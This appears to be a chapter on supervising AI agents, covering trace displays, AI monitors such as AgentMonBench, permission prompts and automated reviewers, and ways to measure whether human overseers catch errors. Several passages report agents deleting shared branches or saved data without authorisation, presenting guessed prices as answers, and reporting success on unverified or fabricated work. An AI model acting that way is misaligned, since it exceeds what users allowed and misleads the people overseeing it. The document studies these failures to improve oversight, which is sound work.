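Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, suggests a "free lunch" that would avoid the choice the lumberjack effect seems to force between good results while automation works and safety when it fails. He argues that people lose track of a highly automated task because they remember less about actions they didn't choose themselves and can't see what the automation is doing. Handing some decisions back to people addresses the first problem but gives up part of the benefit of automation. A clearer display might address the second without that loss.

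He supports this with an experiment on 48 people with air traffic control experience. A computer recommended manoeuvres, such as a climb, to keep aircraft apart. The ordinary radar display shows traffic from above, with no picture of altitude, so half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side. After several periods in which every recommendation was right, the computer recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to another.

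Controllers without the side view handled this first failure much worse than routine conflicts. Performance dropped far less among those with the side view, who also did slightly better in routine work and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. Wickens combined results from two experiments, and notes that a full test would also include the failure of a less automated aid.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that explaining automation helps. The side view showed where the aircraft were, which would help a controller even without computer advice. It was useful when the advice was wrong because it didn't depend on the advice.

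In another experiment that Wickens describes, the display did depend on the automation. An orange line on the screen marked the recommended path for a simulated robotic arm, and in one condition an autopilot followed it. On the seventh trial, someone had entered the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The line correctly showed where the autopilot was going, as level 1 of the transparency model requires, but it couldn't reveal the error because it came from the same coordinates.

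### Three studies of a web agent's trace

*Magentic-UI* is a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files under a person's supervision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (February 2026), describes three studies that tested ways of displaying the agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew about agents.

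In the first study, participants used the standard trace, which lists the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions, with screenshots alongside. They ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. On the aquarium comparison task, 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct answer.

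In another task, the participant believed the trace when it listed three items added to an online pizza order, although the browser showed only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and trusted it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants imagined returning to a finished task, and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

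- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation display gave a written justification, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- The specification display listed what the answer had to satisfy and whether the agent had satisfied it, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

The researchers prepared all three by hand and kept the full trace available. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

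| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer most often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent that misreads a price can still visit the right website and follow a logical plan, so its process looks much the same as a correct one. Developers who approve code because the agent's plan looks sound take a similar risk. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays suggested unjustified confidence.

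The comparison has two weaknesses. Each display was used with different tasks, so the errors may have been easier to catch in the specification's tasks. People also consulted the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They may have caught some of the extra errors because they checked longer and more thoroughly. That could still count in the specification's favour if the specification prompted the extra checking.

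### What can twelve people show?

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Standard trace | New display | Effect size *g* | 95% confidence interval |
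|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken when people found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples. People found errors 41 seconds faster with the new display, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives −0.66. With unrounded figures and the correction, *g* is about −0.65. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

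The confidence interval shows which true effects are reasonably compatible with the data. For time, it runs from a saving of about a minute and a half to a loss of a few seconds, so the display probably saves time but might not. For accuracy, it includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so 12 people are too few to tell whether the display has an effect.

The reported averages also imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that users of the standard trace had rejected. An increase in the true rate of finding errors from 54% to 70% would be valuable, but researchers would need about 140 judgements of wrong answers with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need more if judgements by the same person tend to agree.

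Of the three effects, only the rise in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. The calculation compares just 11 missed errors per display and treats them as independent, although some came from the same people. The result is best treated as a warning that needs a larger test.

The researchers suspect, plausibly, that the new display's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. But the researchers based these symbols on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick.

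Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They could search the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use. Without that effort, both the standard trace and a display full of green ticks might do worse than they did here.

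### Can another AI pick out what matters?

The researchers at Microsoft wrote their requirements, assumptions and links by hand. To provide them for every task, a developer would need a program that finds the important parts of a trace. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues released AgentMonBench, a test for such programs that evaluates AI monitors rather than people.

A monitor has to find consequential decisions that the agent made without asking the user. A decision is consequential if it affects the task's goals, its constraints or how someone should interpret the result. Even a sensible decision can be consequential. For example, dropping incomplete records from a dataset changes which people the analysis describes, and the user may want a say in that.

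The benchmark has three sets of 100 software examples:

- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements from a program's documentation. The monitor has to find what the program does that the documentation no longer specifies.
- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to a program's documented behaviour that its existing tests don't detect. One example replaces exact matching with similarity of meaning, which changes what an evaluation score represents.
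- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions from *SWE-chat*, stopping just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to organise the material for a monitor, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program builds it by fixed rules, without using a language model. For a session, it works as follows:

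1. It divides the trace into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph the agent wrote or a command and its result, and records where each came from.
2. It groups related pieces into behaviours, each linking what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported back.
3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task.
4. It links tasks that follow one another or that refer to earlier ones.

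For a program's code, each behaviour instead links a condition, an operation and its result. The connections show which parts call others or pass data to them. The monitor receives the parts that match the requirements, along with their immediate neighbours. In the clean-up example, the request to keep saved data and the command that deleted it could be hundreds of lines apart in the trace. The graph could place them close together, but the monitor would still have to recognise the conflict.

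The graph improved most scores across eight AI models. The table gives four results for one of them, Kimi K3.

| Measure for Kimi K3 | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Score for locating changed code in SilentSwap (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| FeedbackTrace sessions where it cited a correct piece of evidence | 55% | 61% |
| FeedbackTrace sessions it flagged that contained a decision worth raising | 50% | 58% |
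| Sessions it flagged that contained no such decision | 40% | 30% |

The last two rows come from a separate test in which half of the sessions had a decision worth raising. Such sessions may be rarer in real work. If 10 sessions in 100 had one, the monitor with the graph would flag about 6 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so fewer than one alert in five would be worth the operator's time. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged 84% of the sessions with nothing to raise, even with the graph. All eight models ran with their reasoning turned off or set low, so these figures may understate what they can do.

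Finding the relevant evidence was often easier than interpreting it. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors on FeedbackTrace and found that the input had contained the relevant evidence every time. In most failures on the other two sets, the monitor had also received the right code. The students who opened every reading on the life-support system and still accepted a wrong diagnosis had a similar problem.

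Sun and colleagues also gave the graph to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with instructions on when and how to review its work. In one task, all four checks of a connection to an outside service passed, and Codex at first took this as proof that the connection worked. With the review system, it inspected the record and found that the checks had reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. It told the user that the live connection remained unverified.

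Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks of this kind with the review system, and in none without it. Each task was run once with the system and once without. The instructions to review may have helped as much as the graph. Nobody in this work measured whether people find more errors when they see the graph or a monitor's alerts.

### Information that could prove the agent wrong

People in the military planning experiment made better decisions when they saw the agent's reasons, but many people in the Magentic-UI studies accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The difference may be due to what else they knew. The military planners had alerts to compare with the agent's reasons, while someone checking the price of an aquarium ticket could compare the agent's process only with her own idea of a sensible one, unless she looked up the price herself.

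A designer can apply the same test to anything on a display by asking how often it would look the same if the agent's work were wrong. Suppose 10% of an agent's pizza orders contain a mistake. If all the ticks are green for 95% of correct orders and 80% of faulty ones, an order with all green ticks still has about a 9% chance of containing a mistake. If the shopping cart looks right to the operator for every correct order and only 5% of faulty ones, an order whose cart looks right has about a 0.6% chance of containing a mistake.

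By this test, the most useful information comes from outside the agent's account, such as the contents of the cart or the altitude of an aircraft. The air traffic experiment is the best evidence for this. A list of assumptions and failed searches also helps, even though it comes from the agent, because it shows the operator where to look. The evidence for such a list is weaker, mostly a few participants' comments and the specification's uncertain advantage over the flowchart. Uncertainty estimates helped people reject bad plans in one experiment but added nothing in another, so they need testing in each setting.

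An orderly account of the agent's process mainly reassures operators, as do check marks based only on the agent's own claims and citations that nobody opens. Several participants in the second Magentic-UI study accepted wrong answers because supporting evidence was present. Operators may still need an outline of the process to navigate a trace, and some participants felt lost without one. But the outline shouldn't be the most prominent thing on the screen or carry a mark that looks like approval.

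A display can start with the few facts that would change the answer, because putting outside evidence beside every step would make the display as long as the trace. For the aquarium, the first line could be "Child's price not found; estimate used", with a link to the official price list.

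## When should an agent need human approval?

A good display can't protect people if the agent acts before anyone looks at it. Designers can have the agent wait for a person's approval (management by consent), let it act unless the person objects (management by exception), or leave the task to the person and have the agent critique their work.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | What the person has to notice | How it tends to fail |
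|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The agent proposes, then waits | A fault in the proposal | She approves something she hasn't understood |
| Exception | The agent, unless she stops it | That something is going wrong, while there is time to act | She steps in too late, or stops something that would have worked |
| Critiquing | The person | Whether the criticism is right | The critic interrupts too often, or she consults it too late |

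Consent and exception free a person from performing the task, as Lewis and colleagues noted, but not from monitoring it.

Consent protects a person only if she knows what she is permitting, even though it looks like the safest of the three because nothing happens without permission. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports an experiment in which 30 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, because either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, so they could not make informed decisions about what the machine proposed. Approval requests from software agents have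 the same weakness, since they show a command when the danger often lies in its effects.

Management by exception, in which a person steps in only when there is a problem, depends on timing. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods examined proposals to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths while air traffic controllers managed by exception. They described the controller's dilemma. If she steps in early, she may redirect two aircraft that would have avoided each other anyway, but if she waits until she is sure, she has less time to separate them. Someone supervising an agent that can delete hundreds of files a second may have no time to step in.

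### A critic in the blood bank

Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could react with donated blood. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a program that critiques technologists while they do this. According to Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, the program looks for wrong steps, missed steps, an incomplete procedure, an answer that doesn't fit the data, and an answer that is improbable from the start. For example, an Rh-negative patient very rarely has anti-E alone.

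Technologists with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than technologists with no computer support. If the critic had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million. The critic's users also tended to do better on the one case of the four for which its knowledge was not fully adequate, though that difference was not statistically significant.

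A pilot study with 32 certified technologists compared critiquing with delegation. One version of an expert system completed subtasks when the technologist asked, and the other critiqued her as she did them herself. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes both versions. The paper went online in 2020, but the study dates from the 1990s. The version that did the subtasks led to 29% more errors. According to Irandoust, the extra errors came from a case that the system's knowledge did not properly cover. When the system was competent, the number of wrong final answers did not differ significantly between the versions.

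With so few people, a 29% increase could mean only nine wrong answers instead of seven. But an increase fits the experiments on automation bias, and Guerlain and colleagues offer a good explanation. A technologist who has worked through a case herself has some basis for judging the computer's reasoning, while one who asked the computer to do a step has to reconstruct that reasoning or trust it.

Errors rose among technologists at every level of competence, probably for different reasons. Some did not know the computer's strategy, so they could not tell when it was unsuitable. Others used a similar strategy but may have misunderstood what knowledge was built into the computer, because it gave them no regular feedback. Those whose own knowledge matched the computer's may have relied on it too much.

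Critics can also work with very limited knowledge. One program with only 24 rules helped both amateur and expert kitchen designers. But a critic's users still have to do the task themselves, and people usually delegate to an agent to avoid that. Critiquing therefore suits work where avoiding errors matters more than saving time.

Feedback also has to come at the right moment. Irandoust describes a study in which designers could ask a critic for comments, but often asked so late that fixing the problem was too expensive. A critic that comments unprompted avoids this delay, but it can break a designer's concentration and make her forget what she was about to do. After doctors complained about having to override ONCOCIN, a medical program that recommended treatments, its designers changed it to let the doctor propose a treatment first and to comment only if its own plan differed enough to matter.

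### Calling a play

In team sports, a coach can call a play by name because the players have already agreed on what it involves. Miller and Parasuraman applied this idea to automation. A person chooses a play and sets its priorities, and the agents work out the details within those limits.

*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes a US military system called IMPACT that works this way. An operator planning a mission for several unmanned vehicles picks a play and sets how much weight to give to timeliness, sensors and weapons. The agents produce plans and show how well each meets her priorities, and she chooses among them. Suppose a ground robot sent to watch a bridge falls behind schedule just as the task becomes more urgent. She can raise the weight on timeliness and have the agents plan again, or suggest sending an aircraft and have them assess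 the consequences.

She approves a whole plan by comparing it with criteria she set herself. In the programme's final simulation, active military personnel used the system to plan realistic missions. Barnes and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the combination is useful, not as a measured comparison with another method. They report that the hardest part was joining the separate reasoning programs into one system that a person could deal with as a whole.

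### Shifting control when people are busy

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as the person's workload changes. An agent might take over decisions without asking during a busy period, then return them to the person when the workload falls.

This can go wrong if the agent takes over the wrong work. In an experiment with a simulated ground robot, 60 students had to drive it along a route, look for threats in its video feed and watch a map for changes. The map task alternated between easy and hard. One group had an aid that made a sound whenever the map changed, and the other had an aid that drove the robot. Turning on the sound aid only in the hard periods reduced the students' workload compared with leaving it on throughout, but doing the same with the driving aid increased it.

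The students had too much to look at, but the driving was easy, so automating it relieved them of little. Switching may also have given them one more thing to keep track of. If an approval system adapts to workload by no longer requesting approval when the operator is busy, it removes her check just when she is least likely to notice a mistake afterwards. Barnes and colleagues suggest automating rapid emergency responses and leaving strategic decisions to people, which divides the work by type of decision rather than by how tired the person is.

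### One dangerous command among the prompts

Coding agents have mostly used a simpler form of consent, a prompt before each action that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well these prompts work. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what behaviour it measured. They worked in a purpose-built environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

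Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer checks actions in place of the user. The reviewer blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
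| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped by only about 0.6 percentage points.

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. Those commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so the testers were a poor backup for the reviewer.

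Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. The drop could reflect fatigue or a difference between the testers, since each saw only one planted command and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

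### What the test leaves open

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The difference between 143 and 937 is far too large to be due to chance, but the company chose the commands and the setting. An independent group could repeat the test with its own commands.

The test environment probably made the testers less careful. They had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Someone with important work on the same disk has more reason to read a command that deletes files.

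Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This makes it less likely that the test result was due only to the artificial setting. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and the safety systems may not flag the two kinds of session equally well.

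The test also left out the user's main advantage, which is knowing what she wants. Whether deleting a folder is a mistake, for example, depends on whether she wanted it gone. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so catching them took attention and some technical knowledge but little knowledge of anyone's goals. The result is strong evidence that people don't read routine prompts carefully, but much weaker evidence of how well they judge an action they have stopped to consider.

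In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts, which may just mean that most of the actions were safe. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Many people have also stopped answering permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Experienced users are especially likely to approve actions automatically. If people who no longer answer prompts don't use an automated reviewer, their agents' actions will probably go unreviewed.

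### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the reviewer. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and users can inspect the edits later. A language model reviews riskier actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first pass flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second pass reconsiders only the flagged actions.

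| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user authorised that it missed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |

With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user could quickly say whether she consents, which is a good reason to ask her. Anthropic accepts that the reviewer may be worse than the existing process for anyone who carefully checks every action before approving it, and says it doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

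Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer in the coding tool Cursor can open files before it decides, because a command to run a script reveals little about what the script does. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see the results of the agent's earlier actions, so if the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

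In both Cursor and Claude Code, a blocked agent first looks for a safer way to continue. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, but only about 7% of chats include any interruption for the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### When is a prompt worth the interruption?

An approval prompt is worthwhile only if catching errors saves more time than the prompt takes. The test results can be used to estimate when that happens.

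Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 actions in 1,000 are dangerous and that answering a prompt takes five seconds. If people refuse 13.6% of dangerous actions, about one prompt in 3,700 prevents harm. Answering 3,700 prompts takes about five hours, so the prompts are worthwhile only if a dangerous action would, on average, do more harm than losing five hours of someone's time.

If an automated reviewer also checks the actions, the person adds only the 6 catches in 1,053 that the reviewer would have missed. She would then answer almost 88,000 prompts for each additional dangerous action she stopped, which takes about 122 hours. If she were more careful and refused half of the dangerous actions that the reviewer missed, the time would fall to about 13 hours.

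By this estimate, a prompt before every action is hard to justify once a reviewer is in place. A prompt still makes sense before an agent deletes a company's live database, because the loss could far exceed 122 hours and such requests are rare enough to take little time. The same reasoning supports a prompt before an agent messages customers or spends money, if the result would be hard to reverse.

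### Fewer and larger approvals

Asking people to approve plans instead of individual commands can make better use of their attention. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which the user is well placed to judge, and the user sees it before the agent has done any damage. The military operator who chooses among plans is in a similar position, as is a developer who works out a plan with an agent before it writes any code.

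But nobody in Anthropic's test planted a dangerous step in a plan. Users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that they have opinions about them, but they might miss a dangerous step in a long plan just as often as people did in the test with commands. Researchers would need to run a similar test with plans to find out whether users catch the errors.

A larger approval can also make it less clear what the user agreed to. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a software project). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Approving a plan to "clean up old branches" would have left the same doubt, and an automated reviewer could have treated that approval as permission to delete the shared branches.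 The user's intent would have been clear if they had approved a plan to "delete these 14 branches from the shared server". Larger approvals therefore work best if the plan lists any actions the agent can't undo and the agent has to ask again before going beyond the plan.

An automated reviewer can also reduce the number of prompts by choosing which actions a person sees. Suppose again that 2 actions in 1,000 are dangerous. At the combined error rates for both passes, the reviewer would flag about four safe actions and, on average, 1.7 dangerous ones. The person would answer about six prompts instead of 1,000, and about three in ten would concern a real danger. She would have a much better reason to read them, and people tend to check automation more carefully after seeing it fail, but no test here shows that she would read these prompts more carefully. Anthropic's system also sends most refusals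 back to the agent, which interrupts the user less but gives her less chance to learn what the agent gets wrong.

### Who evaluates the reviewer?

An automated reviewer is itself an agent, so someone has to evaluate it too. Its mistakes are harder to notice than a bad plan, because a dangerous action it allows looks like any other allowed action. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, its approval lowers the chance that an action is dangerous from 0.2% to about 0.03%. An agent that attempted 10,000 such actions would still carry out three or four dangerous ones.

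This doesn't lead to an endless chain of reviewers, because people can evaluate a reviewer under better conditions than they can approve an action. They can collect cases in advance, take time to decide the right answers and measure how often the reviewer is wrong. Gomes and McPeak's team labelled 6,122 actions from its own developers' sessions and added invented cases for dangers that rarely occur in normal work. When the team changed its policy on what to block, it had to relabel the cases or rebuild the test set. It also ran the same case several times. Mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, usually meant that the instructions were too vague. Gomes and McPeak report how often their reviewer interrupts people but not how often it misses something dangerous, which is the figure people most need when deciding whether to rely on it.

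Whoever builds the reviewer also decides how to balance false alarms against missed dangerous actions. If 2 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, Anthropic's second pass avoids about 390 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it lets through. That trade-off may suit someone building a personal website but not a hospital's records department. Both companies let users or organisations adjust some settings, but users can't choose sensibly without knowing the error rates for their kind of work.

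Those rates may change as the reviewers are used for other work. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that from the following week it would also be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but the August figures cover only Claude Code. A reviewer that recognises a command to wipe a disk may be less reliable at noticing that an email to one client reveals another client's prices, and the person who could notice may no longer see the email before the agent sends it.

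## How can an organisation tell whether its oversight works?

An organisation that requires human approval can easily count how often its staff approve an agent's proposals, but the count is poor evidence that anyone is checking them. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous, and Carla and David each review all of them. Both reject 30 actions, which gives them the same approval rate of 97%, but Carla's rejections include 4 of the dangerous actions and David's include none.

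### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two cases. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to oversight. It sorts decisions into four kinds:

| Decision | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Hit (dangerous action rejected) | 4 | 0 |
| Miss (dangerous action approved) | 1 | 5 |
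| False alarm (harmless action rejected) | 26 | 30 |
| Correct acceptance (harmless action approved) | 969 | 965 |

Carla's hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 2.6% (26 of 995). David's rates are 0% and 3.0%. Someone who rejected 30 actions at random would miss all five dangerous ones about 86% of the time, so David may not be reading the requests at all.

The theory also separates a person's ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, called sensitivity or d′, from her general willingness to reject:

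d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Carla's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.94), or 2.78. A person who can't tell the two kinds of action apart has a d′ of 0.

Suppose an accident elsewhere in the company makes Carla more cautious, and she starts to reject 10% of harmless actions. If her d′ stays the same, her hit rate rises to 93% and her approval rate falls to about 90%. She has only become more willing to reject actions, though her manager might conclude that she has become a better judge. In every 3,000 actions, she now catches two more dangerous ones and rejects about 220 more harmless ones.

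Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe how such decisions go wrong. An overseer looks for cues of a problem and gathers evidence until she has enough to intervene. She can fail because a cue isn't available, she doesn't notice it, or she misinterprets it. For example, an agent might guess the price of a child's aquarium ticket. If its summary omits the guess, only a fuller report would help. If the guess is buried in a long trace, a clearer display might help. If the overseer notices the guess but thinks it is close enough, training might help.

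In ordinary work, nobody has marked the five dangerous actions, so a miss looks like a correct approval until it does damage. An auditor who re-examined 100 of David's 970 approvals at random would have a 42% chance of finding at least one of his five misses. She would do better to concentrate on actions that could cause serious harm.

### Four conditions

Counting errors doesn't explain why an operator makes them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions:

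- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Causal power.** She can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Self-control.** She can choose an action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that outweighs this.

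The table applies these conditions to the traveller's flight agent, the laboratory's microscope scheduler and the agent that relays reports during a search.

| Condition | Flight agent (individual support) | Microscope scheduler (teammate) | Relay agent (team support) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | The traveller knows what she wants and can read the itinerary | The operator needs the agent's priorities and the promises it has made to Ana and Ben | Someone needs a record of what people sent and what others received |
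| Causal power | She can refuse until the agent pays for a non-refundable ticket | The operator can restore Ben's slot only before his samples spoil | Someone can resend a lost report, if it still matters |
| Self-control | She is busy with other work | The operator needs time set aside for checking | The incident commander may have more clues than she can absorb |
| Fitting intentions | She bears the loss, but also wants to be finished | The operator may want the microscope herself | Everyone may assume that checking is someone else's job |

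The traveller comes closest to meeting all four without help. The organisation has to appoint someone to oversee the relay agent before it can check whether that person meets them.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An operator who had no way to notice or stop an error shouldn't be blamed for it, but Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes use overseers as scapegoats for failures of design or management.

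The conditions are more useful for diagnosing problems with oversight than for measuring how well it works. How much knowledge and power is "sufficient" depends on the task, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. They also acknowledge that establishing how factors such as training or time pressure affect each condition will take considerable research. An organisation can use the list to find out why David misses errors, but it needs other evidence to find out whether he misses them.

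### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct way to measure a hit rate is to plant errors. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest giving people who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. In support, they cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. In Anthropic's test, most testers approved a planted dangerous command. The test used one such command per person, which was enough to assess a method across a thousand people but not to assess any individual.

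Someone who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could plausibly have a true hit rate from about 49% to 94%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 60%, an organisation needs about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after. A team that pools its results can reach those numbers much sooner than one person can.

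Planting so many errors will probably make the measured hit rate higher than the rate for real errors on an ordinary day. Adding 80 errors to work that contains 5 real ones makes errors 17 times as common, and people check automation more carefully after they have seen it fail. The measured rate also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A command that wipes a disk is much easier to plant than a plausible misunderstanding of what a team wants.

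The method is easiest to use in the individual-support role, because a planted command never has to run. A planted booking in the microscope schedule could spoil Ben's samples, and a false footprint could send searchers up the wrong valley. Errors like these should be planted only in exercises, or in work where a second person is ready to remove them. With a relay agent, an organisation could also withhold a harmless test report and see whether anyone asks for it.

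Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing the agent in a similar way, by giving it a task it can't complete, such as summarising a file that someone has deliberately deleted. If it returns a summary anyway, the organisation knows not to rely on the agent's reports of success.

### Cheaper warning signs

Other measures take less preparation, and several use records that an organisation may already keep. All of them can mislead.

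| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or take no longer when the work is more complex | An expert may have become faster, and an open window doesn't mean anyone is reading |
| Overrides | The operator disagrees with the agent less and less | The agent may have improved |
| Requests for evidence | She asks for no more information when the stakes rise | She may already know enough |
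| Situation awareness probes | She can't describe what the agent is doing, why, or what will happen next | The questions can prompt her to pay attention, and someone who answers well may still not act |
| Audits of reports against logs | The agent's account differs from what it did | An accurate report can describe the wrong work |

To probe situation awareness, an investigator typically pauses a simulation, hides the displays and asks questions. The questions must cover the state of the work, such as whether a valve is open, and not just which readings are important.

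Review time is the weakest of these measures on its own, because people can look at every relevant reading and still miss an error, as some of the life-support students did.

Combining measures can resolve some of the ambiguity. If overrides fall but an operator still catches the same share of planted errors, the agent has probably improved, but if both fall, she is probably checking less. Mitchell and colleagues present the measure of requests for evidence as a new proposal. They also propose tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could reveal the training loop they fear.

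### Testing the person and the agent together

Oversight may not be worth having even if its hit rate is good. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where one group proposed comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. It also suggested measuring costs, the operator's knowledge and mental load, how well her tools detect problems, and how long interventions take.

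We can make the comparison for Carla and David with invented numbers. Suppose each dangerous action that goes ahead wastes 600 minutes, each wrongly rejected action wastes 20, and reviewing all 1,000 actions takes 83.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions (minutes) | False alarms (minutes) | Review (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
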